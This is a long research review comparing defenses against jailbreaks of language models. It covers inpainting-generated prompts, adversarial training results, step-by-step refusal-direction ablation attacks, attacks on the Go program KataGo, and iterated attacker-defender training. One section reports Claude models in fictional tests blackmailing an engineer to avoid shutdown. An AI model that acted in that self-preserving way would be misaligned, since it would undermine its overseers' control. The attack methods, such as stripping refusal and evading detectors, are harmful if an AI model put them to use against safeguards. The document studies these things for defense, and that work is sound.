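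To collect data-specific prompts, researchers have to work backward from a harmful answer to the prompts that could have led to it. This is awkward with an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so researchers can hold the answer fixed and let the model write the prompt, a method called inpainting. Hu and colleagues took prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models. The inpainted prompts transferred far better than optimized suffixes.

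Their defense, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on these prompts. For each of 100 harmful requests, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B wrote 1,000 prompts. The researchers ran them all on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful answers. They then applied CAT, the method that disturbs embeddings, to the 1,600 prompts they had kept:

L = log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(refusal | x + δ) + λ × (drift from the original model)

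Here x is a generated prompt, and δ is the disturbance that maximizes the first two terms. The last term, weighted by λ, is measured on ordinary conversations and keeps the model helpful.

### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over the real distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers, and let R_diff be the same average with prompts from the diffusion model. Then

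|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

The loss must always lie between −M and M. The number ε measures how much the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones. For each harmful answer, there is a largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts, and ε is the average of these gaps. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same prompt.

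The bound holds because turning one distribution into the other means moving a share ε of the probability from some prompts to others. The loss lies between −M and M, so it changes by at most 2M on the share that moves, and the average loss changes by at most 2Mε.

Suppose M = 5 and the diffusion model writes only in English, while 30% of real harmful prompts are in other languages. Then ε is at least 0.3, and the bound allows a gap of 3 or more. A model could have an excellent R_diff and still fail on every non-English request. If ε is close to 1, the bound is about 2M, which is nearly uninformative because two averages between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M.

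Hu and colleagues do not estimate ε, which could easily be large because a request can be worded in so many ways. The theorem also compares full averages, whereas the training used only 16 prompts per request, chosen for being unusually effective. The loss above is also unbounded. The researchers note that clipping would bound it, but they removed the loss thresholds from their version of CAT because the models became more robust without them. The theorem explains why a better prompt generator should help, but it doesn't show that this one is good enough.

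### Results on Llama-3-8B

The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and five attacks. Two of them, GCG and PAIR, also appeared in earlier experiments. Best-of-N makes 1,000 random changes to a request's spelling, capitalization and word order. The repeated-request attack asks the plain question 1,000 times. The inpainting attack used a fixed set of 1,024 diffusion prompts. An attack counted as successful if at least one attempt worked.

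The comparison included circuit breakers and a version of *MixAT*. Circuit breakers train a model to divert the activations that lead to harmful text, and *MixAT* combines text attacks with perturbed embeddings. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers harmless requests that sound risky.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
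|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Disturbed embeddings (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| *MixAT* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

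The older defenses do badly against the inpainting attack, even though it wasn't adapted to them. *MixAT* fails on 77 requests out of 100 and latent adversarial training on 94, hardly better than the untrained model. Without the inpainting column, *MixAT* would have the best average, 2.5%, and latent adversarial training would also look strong.

DAT's 32% is for a type of attack it was trained on. The same technique, with the same kind of model, produced its training prompts from a different collection of requests. The other four columns are a fairer test of whether DAT protects against unfamiliar attacks, and it did no better than CAT on them overall. It did better against PAIR, worse against GCG, and about the same against the other two. On this model, training on natural prompts closed the gap it was designed to close but added little protection against other attacks.

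The improvement on inpainting, at least, is real. CAT and DAT answered exactly the same share of harmless requests, a closer match than in most comparisons of defenses. A general tendency to refuse therefore can't explain why the attack succeeded on 88 requests against CAT and 32 against DAT.

DAT did better on Qwen2.5-14B, where it reduced the rate for "at least one attack" to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for *MixAT*. It also beat CAT against PAIR (0% compared with 14%) and Best-of-N (2% compared with 11%). But the comparison is less even here, because DAT's search for disturbances took 40 steps and CAT's took 20, and the DAT model answered fewer harmless requests (46.4% compared with 54.4%).

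### The control that produced a patch

The control model, which was trained on the diffusion prompts without disturbing the embeddings, gives the most informative result in the table. It had the lowest inpainting rate of any model, 23%, yet Best-of-N still succeeded on 88 of the 100 requests. Its training was clearly a patch, because random misspellings and capital letters could defeat a model that had learned to refuse fluent, carefully worded prompts.

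CAT has the opposite weakness. Best-of-N never succeeded against it, but inpainting succeeded on 88 requests. Each half of the method alone left the model open to at least one attack on 88% of requests, and using both reduced this to 36%. The two halves cover different sets of disturbances.

Even this patch had some wider benefit. GCG's success rate fell by about half, PAIR's fell from 30% to 13%, and the rate for repeated requests fell from 33% to 4%, although some of this may be extra caution, since the model also refused more harmless requests. The training may also have halved the chance that any one Best-of-N attempt works. If every attempt has the same independent chance, a 99% success rate with 1,000 attempts per request means that about one attempt in 220 works, and an 88% rate means about one in 470. This calculation is rough because real requests differ in difficulty. Halving the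 chance per attempt would help against a casual user but hardly at all against a program that keeps trying.

### More prompts and better prompts

Hu and colleagues also varied the training prompts. Going from one diffusion prompt per harmful request to 16 lowered the inpainting success rate from 54% to 22%. (The main results give 32% for 16 prompts, but the models in this experiment answered only about 40% of the harmless requests, so they were more cautious.)

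The choice of prompts mattered even more than the number. A model trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 generated prompts still failed on 61% of requests, which is worse than training on a single effective one. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training prompts must be data-specific. But both sets came from the same diffusion model and differed in how well they worked on the model being trained. The experiment therefore shows that training on attacks that succeed works better, but it doesn't show that natural prompts are better than artificial ones.

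The same finding matters for training examples written from an interpretability discovery, because an example may activate the right internal feature and still fail to jailbreak the model. The model might learn very little from such an example. Running each example on the model before training is a quick way to check whether the jailbreak works.

### The cost in harmless requests

The original Llama answered 66% of the harmless requests that sound risky, and the DAT model answered 46.4%. Yu and colleagues reported 97% for the same original model on this kind of request, so the scoring must have been stricter here, and only comparisons within the table mean much. Even so, a drop of almost 20 points is large. It did not show up in general knowledge tests, where MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

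Developers can make the model refuse fewer harmless requests by choosing a larger λ or a weaker search. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was not very resistant to inpainting, about the same as the earlier defenses. The circuit-breaker model seems to avoid this trade-off, but its developers had trained it on the same requests used in this test.

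### Translations and code

Hu and colleagues open their argument with requests in other languages or in the past tense, but they tested neither. Chen and colleagues ran the translation test as part of their work on target-free latent training, which learns many disturbances at once and needs no harmful answers. They retrained several defenses on the same three base models with the same kind of add-on weights, and tested all of them on translated requests and on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request inside a coding task. These are average harmfulness scores from 0 to 100, not success rates:

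| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, translated | Qwen2.5-7B, code | Llama-3-8B, translated | Llama-3-8B, code | Mistral-7B, translated | Mistral-7B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| Targeted latent training | 6.4 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 |
| ReFAT | 5.9 | 18.9 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 22.3 |
| DeepRefusal | 5.6 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 19.1 | 10.2 | 22.0 |
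| DAT | 6.0 | 19.4 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 9.9 | 21.4 |
| Target-free latent training | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

The four older methods lowered the scores for translated requests by 54% to 71% and those for code by only 12% to 19%. Their scores for code were within 1.5 points of one another on every model, although ReFAT and DeepRefusal use an interpretability finding, targeted latent training searches for disturbances without one, and DAT generates new prompts. Using the refusal direction made almost no difference on this test, and neither did DAT's wider range of prompts, even for translations.

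The contrast is likely because a translated request still means the same thing, and the model may represent its harmfulness much as it does in English, while CodeChameleon hides the meaning until the model has decoded the request. This explanation would fit Chua and colleagues' finding that a related attack, CodeAttack, suppresses both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal.

Yu and colleagues attributed ReFAT's failure in Italian to the English prompts used to compute the refusal direction. If those prompts were the main cause, ReFAT should have done worse than the other methods on translated requests, but it did not.

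DeepRefusal's score for code is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues reported that DeepRefusal almost completely stopped CodeAttack on Llama-3-8B, but in this retest on the same model it lowered the score for CodeChameleon only from 22.3 to 19.1. The attacks, scoring and training data all differ, and the retest may not have included the harmful openings that Xie and colleagues found important. The two attacks may also have less in common than their names suggest. If so, "requests hidden in code" is too broad to count as one family, and success against one attack is weak evidence about the other.

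### Where target-free training does better

Target-free training is the only method in the comparison that protects well against CodeChameleon, reducing the attack's score by 63% to 73%. Its lead on the other attacks is smaller. On Llama-3-8B, CodeChameleon accounted for nearly three quarters of target-free training's total lead over DAT across the seven attacks in the full test. On Qwen and Mistral, the share was between a third and two fifths. Target-free training's weakest results on those two models were against TAP, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. It scored 11.6 on Qwen and 11.2 on Mistral, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for DAT.

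The better protection generally did not come from refusing more harmless requests. On Qwen, the target-free model refused 12.5% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 16.7% for ReFAT and 18.1% for DeepRefusal. On Llama, the figures were 19.5%, 29.9% and 32.3%. On Mistral, it refused slightly more than either, though all three stayed below 5%. The training data included 1,000 other requests from the same over-refusal benchmark, so developers shouldn't expect rates this low on other kinds of harmless request.

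Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works against code-based attacks because the search finds disturbances that make the model answer in code. They inspected the typical words in the answers each direction produced and found that some directions were associated with programming, others with role-play and others with foreign languages. Nobody had put examples of these in the training data. This would make the search especially useful, since it would turn an unfamiliar attack into a partly familiar one. However, the evidence is only a set of word clouds. Training without the programming directions and testing against CodeChameleon again would show whether those directions are responsible.

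### How the search keeps its disturbances different

The search rewards each direction for the average shift it causes across a batch of eight harmful requests. If a direction moves one request by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), the average is zero and the direction earns nothing. Directions therefore have to affect many requests in the same way. To count how many different effects a set of directions has, Chen and colleagues use the effective rank:

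effective rank = (sum of the singular values)² / (sum of the squared singular values)

With singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 16/10 = 1.6. A small step that raises the nuclear norm as fast as possible adds the same amount to every positive singular value. Adding 1 to each gives 4 and 2, which raises the effective rank to 36/20 = 1.8. If the search scaled all the shifts by the same factor, the effective rank would stay at 1.6.

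The results of the search inside a real model were less clear-cut. It began with 64 random directions at right angles to one another, whose effects had an effective rank of 55. This fell to 22 after one step and recovered to about 42 by the end, while the share of disturbed answers that were harmful rose from 17% to 67%. The directions therefore ended up stronger but less varied in their effects. Much of the variety came from the random starting point, and the objective probably kept most of it from disappearing, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the directions would have collapsed under another objective in the model.

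They found that 64 dissimilar directions protected as well as all 512, and credited variety rather than number. In a separate experiment on Qwen, going from 16 directions to 64 made the model much more resistant, while going from 64 to 512 helped only a little and made it slightly less useful. The number of directions evidently matters until they cover most of what the search can find. A control without disturbances fitted the training refusals fastest and most closely but was far more vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a low training loss does not indicate a good defense.

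The settings in the main test match the best values in these experiments: 64 directions, batches of eight and, on Qwen, a disturbance strength of 15. Chen and colleagues judged those values partly by jailbreak scores and do not describe a separate set of attacks for tuning, so the seven attacks may have influenced the design.

### Simulated jailbroken activations

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, applies a similar idea without retraining the model. The method alternates between two steps. The first takes activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and shifts them along directions found without any jailbreak examples, to imitate the activations a successful jailbreak would produce. The second trains a small steering mechanism to push such activations back to where the model refuses, while leaving those from harmless requests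 unchanged.

Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreaks. The study also measured how much of the space occupied by real jailbreaks the simulated activations covered, and this coverage grew as the defense improved during training. This check is more direct than those in most studies because it compares the disturbances used in training with the effects of real attacks. But coverage and the defense could both improve during training without one causing the other, and results on six classical families don't show how well the mechanism would handle a new one.

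### What fixed tests leave open

An attack family is useful for testing transfer only until developers train on it. Inpainting attacks were new to models trained with latent adversarial training and *MixAT*, but DAT used them in training, and other developers can now do the same. If they do, their models' resistance to inpainting will be little evidence of transfer, and researchers will need to test with another family.

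Results on fixed tests also depend heavily on which attack families the tests include. The ranking of the defenses on Llama-3-8B changed completely when inpainting was added to the other four attacks, and a sixth attack could change it again. Even for requests and attacks just like those in the test, zero successes on 100 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

The 1,024 inpainting prompts were also the same for every model. An attacker facing DAT could generate new prompts with a different diffusion model, or keep only those that work on the retrained model, as Hu and colleagues did with the original model to create their training data. DAT's 32% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve.

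### Training on cases that resemble the test

Anthropic has faced the same problem with a different kind of failure. In some fictional tests, its Claude models worked as agents and took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this out. Using versions of a commercial model, they tested whether a repair would carry over to situations unlike those used in training. These failures are not jailbreaks, because nobody is trying to trick the model, and the researchers did not find them by looking inside the network.

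Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like the test, in all of which the assistant behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider such training risky, because it removes the visible symptom and makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

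A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. The assistant in these conversations has no tools and nothing to gain. With 3 million tokens of them, the model did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of close imitations, and better on the audit. The unfamiliar setting was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%, barely below where it started.

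Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitations of the test, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak, where they consider direct training sensible. That is reasonable if the jailbreak really is narrow. If it is one symptom of a weakness shared by many attacks, the same objection applies, and a test built from the same jailbreak would be the least likely to reveal the remaining weakness.

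There is also evidence that some repairs carry over to new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and jailbreaks. The strongest methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For each failure, the agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once, which makes a narrow repair less likely to score best. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks for privacy violations, for example. However, two jailbreak benchmarks can contain the same attack families, so success on a new benchmark does not necessarily mean success against a new family.

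In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment comes from experience at one company and concerns character more than jailbreaks. But it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, from a team that now spends much of its time tracing the causes of unwanted behavior in Anthropic's newest models.

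## Repeated rounds: examining and attacking the trained model again

When a model withstands an attack after training, the weakness behind the attack may be gone, or it may have moved somewhere the attack no longer reaches. Testing with a fixed set of prompts can't show which happened. To try to find out, researchers can examine the trained model's internals again, recompute the attack and measure how much harder it has become. In DeepRefusal, for example, the retrained Llama-2 withstood the removal of its old refusal direction but often failed when the attacker calculated a new one.

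### A direction calculated separately for each model

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, a copy trained with disturbed embeddings, and a copy trained with untargeted latent disturbances at the fourth layer. For each version, they calculated a refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then removed the direction from every layer while the model answered 520 harmful requests. They also attacked the models with directions taken from other versions. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model still refused:

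| Model attacked | Its own direction | The chat model's direction | The latently trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Disturbed embeddings | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Against an attack using its own direction, the latently trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary chat model. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%), so the difference could be due to chance. The model trained with disturbed embeddings did clearly better than both.

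The other columns show, however, that the embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of the requests only when the attacker used the direction calculated from that model. It refused 13.7% when the attacker used the latently trained model's direction. The embedding-trained model's own direction was a poor attack, which made the model look more robust than it was. If the attacker uses the most effective of these directions against each model, the chat model refuses 10.8%, the embedding-trained model 13.7% and the latently trained model 16.9%. Latent training does slightly better on this comparison, although none of the three models offers much protection.

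Abbas and colleagues explain the strength of the latently trained model's direction by how that model represents refusal. They subtracted the activations on each harmless instruction from those on its harmful partner and split the resulting table of differences into orthogonal components. The share of the variance that belongs to component i is

share = σᵢ² / (sum of all the σ²)

where σᵢ is the component's singular value. The first two components covered about 74% of the variance in the latently trained model, compared with 54% in the chat model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. The researchers had expected disturbances during training to spread refusal out. Instead, it became more concentrated, and they argue that a single direction can therefore capture more of it.

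This explanation is incomplete. The first component grew only from 49% to 54%, while the second grew from 5% to 20%. Removing one direction can't remove two orthogonal components, so it should, if anything, leave more behind when the second component is stronger. The pairs also combined unrelated instructions, such as a request to exploit software and a request for health tips, so the components may partly reflect topic and style.

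### Removing one direction after another

An attacker with access to a model's internals doesn't have to stop after one direction. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, measured how many directions an attacker has to remove before a model stops refusing. They worked with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small chat model, and repeated these steps up to 20 times:

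1. Keep all the directions found so far switched off, and run the model on 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts.
2. Calculate the difference between the two averages at each of the last five token positions and in each of the first 80% of the layers.
3. Subtract from each candidate any part that lies along a direction already removed.
4. Choose the candidate whose removal most reduces refusal while hardly changing the model's behavior on harmless prompts, and remove it too.

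With k directions d₁ to dₖ, all orthogonal and of length 1, the attack changes the activations to

h' = h − d₁(d₁·h) − d₂(d₂·h) − … − dₖ(dₖ·h)

Each round needs a fresh calculation because removing a direction changes what the later layers compute. These layers can rebuild the refusal signal from the remaining information, possibly in a new direction that nobody could have measured at the start.

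The defense they were most interested in, representation matching, goes after the calculation itself. If training makes the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts equal, an attacker who subtracts one from the other gets nothing. Merchan and colleagues added two terms to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = (fine-tuning loss) + 10 × (gap between the averages) + 100 × (drift from the original model)

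The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, averaged over the layers. The drift is how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's. Penalizing this drift is called distillation. Without the drift term, the model could close the gap by treating harmless requests as harmful.

They counted removals until the model refused fewer than 30% of 500 harmful prompts, with the whole 95% confidence interval below 30%. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts refused before any removal.

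| Training | Removals needed | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98.2 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | 98.6 | 6.2 |
| Distillation, no matching | 5 | 97.8 | 3.6 |
| Matching with distillation | 11 | 95.2 | 3.6 |
| Matching without distillation | more than 20 | 92.6 | 13.8 |
| ReFAT, one epoch | 9 | 100 | 23.8 |
| ReFAT, three epochs | 12 | 100 | 21.2 |

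Fine-tuning and distillation, the controls, each added only one removal, so the rise from 4 to 11 must come mainly from the matching. ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while its current refusal direction is missing, withstood about as many removals but refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. Matching without distillation withstood the most removals and refused fewer harmless prompts than ReFAT. Merchan and colleagues still discount this result, because if a model refuses more of everything, its refusal rate has further to fall before it crosses the 30% line.

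ReFAT's over-refusal is surprising, since Yu and colleagues found almost none. Merchan and colleagues used a much smaller model and different data, and they retrained all the weights instead of a small add-on. In a shorter follow-up experiment with identical data for every copy, the copy trained with ReFAT refused 27.2% of harmless prompts and the one with ordinary fine-tuning refused 15.6%, so the data or the training setup accounts for part of the over-refusal. Combining ReFAT with distillation reduced the rate to 1.6%, and this copy still refused 77.6% of harmful prompts after one removal, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 45.9% to 42.2%.

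In the same experiment, the copy with ordinary fine-tuning refused 98% of harmful prompts after one removal, more than ReFAT's 88%. Eight steps of ordinary training are unlikely to produce a better defense against removal than a method designed for it, so the attack probably found a poor direction for that copy, as apparently happened with Abbas and colleagues' embedding-trained model.

### Where the refusal signal went

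The search covered only the first 80% of the layers because the code that Arditi and colleagues released for finding refusal directions has this limit. When Merchan and colleagues searched every layer, the attack on the matched model needed 3 removals instead of 11. It took its second and third directions from the last two layers, which the earlier search had skipped. Training had apparently moved much of the refusal signal to layers that the standard attack doesn't search.

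When the search covered every layer, the untouched model's refusal rate dipped below 30% after two removals, one removal earlier than the matched model's. But the dip was too small to be statistically certain, and the rate didn't decline steadily afterward or clearly fall below 30% at any point within 20 removals. It is safer to conclude that the matched model lost its advantage than that the untouched model is robust.

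A stronger attack supports the same conclusion. It uses gradients to search directly for a set of directions whose removal prevents refusal, rather than relying on averages. With four directions removed, the matched model refused 22.2% of harmful prompts, the untouched model 31.2% and the one-epoch ReFAT model 53.0%. ReFAT therefore resisted the attack better, although it still refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. The search was also unreliable. The ReFAT model refused 40.8% of harmful prompts with eight directions removed but 75.8% with sixteen. An attacker who can remove sixteen directions can also remove only eight, so the higher figure reflects a failed search rather than a stronger defense.

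The advantage also did not carry over to another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. There, the matched version needed one removal and the untouched version needed two. ReFAT needed four, but it refused 38.2% of harmless prompts.

All these results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with one training run per method. The confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, so a second run might give 7 removals instead of 11. When researchers examine a model can also matter. In Labunets' experiments with varied refusals, vulnerability to removal peaked when the model first reached its highest refusal rate and declined with further training. An attacker who has the weights can easily perform even 20 removals. Merchan and colleagues present their method as a way to study refusal rather than as a defense for open models, and they did not test jailbreak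 prompts.

Hiding the direction on purpose has a similar weakness. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes an earlier defense that adds a decoy signal on harmful prompts, so that an attacker who calculates the refusal direction in the usual way removes the decoy and leaves refusal intact. When attackers adapted their calculation to the defended model, their success rate went back up to 65%. Steering attacks that adapt to their target have also broken hardened models. The method in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* raised the average harmfulness score on 12 of them from 6% to 70%.

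### Go programs retrained against each new attack

The game of Go has a much longer record of attack and repair. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack that causes KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, to form a ring-shaped group of stones and fail to detect that the group is about to be captured. The attacking program otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. Researchers found the attack by training an opponent, not by examining KataGo's internals, but the same question about transfer applies to the repair.

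KataGo learns by playing against itself. Starting in December 2022, its developer began 0.08% of those games from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo gradually became immune to the original attacker, but the attacker began to win again after the researchers trained it further against the repaired program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an updated attacker won 65% of its games against a version of KataGo from December 2023, which had far more of this training. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another variant won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024. In those games, KataGo ran 65,536 steps of search per move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play.

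Tseng and colleagues also found an attack outside the family KataGo was trained against. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking back what it lost. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps of search, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

They then automated the contest, starting from a version of KataGo that had no such training. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender. With a modest amount of search, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. New attackers did much better:

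- The ninth attacker, trained against the final defender, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps of search. Its training had used about a quarter as much compute as the defender's.
- A separate attacker, which started from an early version of the original one and had never met the earlier defenders, won 81% of games at 512 steps. It used less than 5% of the defender's compute.

The training helped. The separate attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps of search, while the original attacker had won 97% against the original KataGo with the same amount of search. But testing the final defender only against past attackers would have made the problem look nearly solved.

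Nearly all the successful attacks still used a ring-shaped group. They differed in its size, its position and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human player. Training protected the defender against the versions it had seen, but not against other versions of the same attack. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either, since a retrained attacker beat the new program in 78% of games.

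Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs never learn the general concept of a ring-shaped group. They infer this from how the programs play, and the inference would be worth testing with interpretability. If the network has a separate feature for each variant, training on more examples of the same kind may only add more of these features.

In some ways a Go program should be easier to defend than a chat model. The attacker can make only legal moves, and the defender doesn't have to trade safety against helpfulness. However, the attackers in Tseng and colleagues' study could run the defender's network without limit and train on huge numbers of games, which is harder to do against a chat model behind a monitored service.

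### An attacker and a defender that both learn

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds of a similar contest with language models. The attacker was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that began with strategies taken from ten papers on jailbreaks. The defender was a model already hardened with circuit breakers. For each of 4,000 harmful goals, the attacker used its failed attempts to revise its strategy and tried again. The researchers also trained it on its successes. In each round, they then retrained the original defender to refuse all the prompts that had worked so far, so that it would still refuse the earlier ones.

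They tested both sides on 100 new goals, with eight attempts at each, and counted a goal as lost if any attempt worked:

| Stage | Goals lost |
|---|---|
| Original defender, before the attacker's training | 55% |
| Original defender, after the attacker's training | 73% |
| Defender after round one, same attacker | 4% |
| Defender after round one, after more attacker training | 9% |
| Defender after round two, same attacker | 7% |

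The successful strategies also changed. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the successes in the first round and less than 5% in the second, when the most common strategies were technical, neutral wording (24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22%). The attacker had far fewer successes in the second round, so these shares don't show that the defender became more vulnerable to neutral wording.

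The final 7% comes from an attacker trained against the previous defender. Nobody trained a new attacker against the final version, so it may be more vulnerable than that figure suggests. In the Go study, the equivalent figure was also in the single digits, and new attackers then won easily. The attacker's small gain in round two, from 4% to 9%, could mean that few weaknesses were left or that five cycles of revision were too few to find more.

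Wang and colleagues tested one strong outside attack that was not among the ten papers and that adapts its prompts to the target. It succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender and 96% after the first round, when the attacker used in training succeeded only 4% of the time. The drop to 38% after the second round is evidence of transfer, but the rates come from a rule-based judge. A language model judge had considered most of the attacks on the original defender unsuccessful, so the rules may count many harmless answers as successes.

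Average performance on ordinary tasks stayed at about 56%, but the score on one programming test rose from 29% to 43%, while accuracy fell from 75% to 68% on school mathematics and from 60% to 54% on following instructions. The researchers also trained the model on XSTest, a standard collection of harmless requests that sound risky. This is a sensible way to limit over-refusal, but it meant that XSTest could no longer measure over-refusal fairly.

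### Whether training on a discovery uses up a test

The same problem could affect interpretability. Developers hope to use it to check whether a model is safe, and some researchers argue that they should therefore never train on its findings. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that if developers train on what a tool reveals about a model's reasoning, the model learns to defeat the tool, and they lose their means of detecting misbehavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022, saying that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts favors both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

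Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. Byrnes makes an exception for a system more like the brain, which, unlike a language model, learns its beliefs and desires separately. A signal from the tool would then change the system's desires without directly changing the beliefs that the tool reads.

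The objection is strongest when the tool's reading is part of the loss. Writing prompts based on a discovery and training the model to refuse them is less risky, because the loss depends only on the model's answers. The discovery can no longer serve as a test after this training, but the tool that led to it may still be useful.

Merchan and colleagues' experiment provides evidence for both sides. Representation matching puts the difference between average activations directly into the loss. After this training, the standard search for refusal directions gave a misleading result, 11 removals instead of 3, which is a small example of what the critics fear. But new probes trained on each finished model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 99% accuracy, whatever the training method.

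The probe result may not extend to deception, the case that worries the critics most. A model has to recognize harmful requests in order to refuse them, so training favors keeping that information, but it does not similarly favor keeping an intention to deceive easy to read.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies to the critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda thinks developers who train against a fixed probe can probably train a new one afterward that works. Nanda is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains, since these could teach the model to represent the property in a form that no simple probe can detect. ReFAT partly tests this worry because it keeps recalculating the refusal direction, and probes could still detect harmfulness in Merchan and colleagues' ReFAT models. But ReFAT teaches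 the model to work without the direction rather than to hide it, so the pressure to hide it is weaker than in the case Nanda describes. Nanda also questions whether interpretability is already a dependable test, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector for language models.

Developers can also hold some interpretability tools back from training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that training on one method can be worthwhile as long as other reliable methods remain, and that the main danger is training on all of them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a small model against one set of probes and uses a second, independently trained set to check whether toxic text is still detectable.

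The same approach would work for weaknesses found through interpretability. As with known attacks, developers would keep some discoveries out of training to use as tests. After training, they would examine the finished model from scratch, searching at least as widely as they did the first time. A search of every layer exposed the problem with representation matching, and in Go, an attacker that had not been trained alongside the defender similarly exposed the defender's weaknesses.

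Withheld discoveries are useful for testing only if they differ enough from the ones used in training. If two features respond to the same role-play trick, training on one and withholding the other would make a very easy test. Withholding a discovery also leaves a known weakness out of the training until the test is finished.

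## Observation of deployed systems: do jailbreaks return after they are patched?

People attack a released model for as long as it is in use, with methods they choose themselves. Laboratory tests can't provide the same evidence about repairs. But this evidence is hard to interpret because nobody sets up a controlled comparison, companies change several defenses at once, and outsiders rarely learn which attacks a company trained on.

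A report that a jailbreak "came back" can mean three different things:

- The same prompt still works, so the developer never repaired it or the repair failed.
- A variant works, for instance the old prompt with a few words changed, so the repair was narrower than the attack family.
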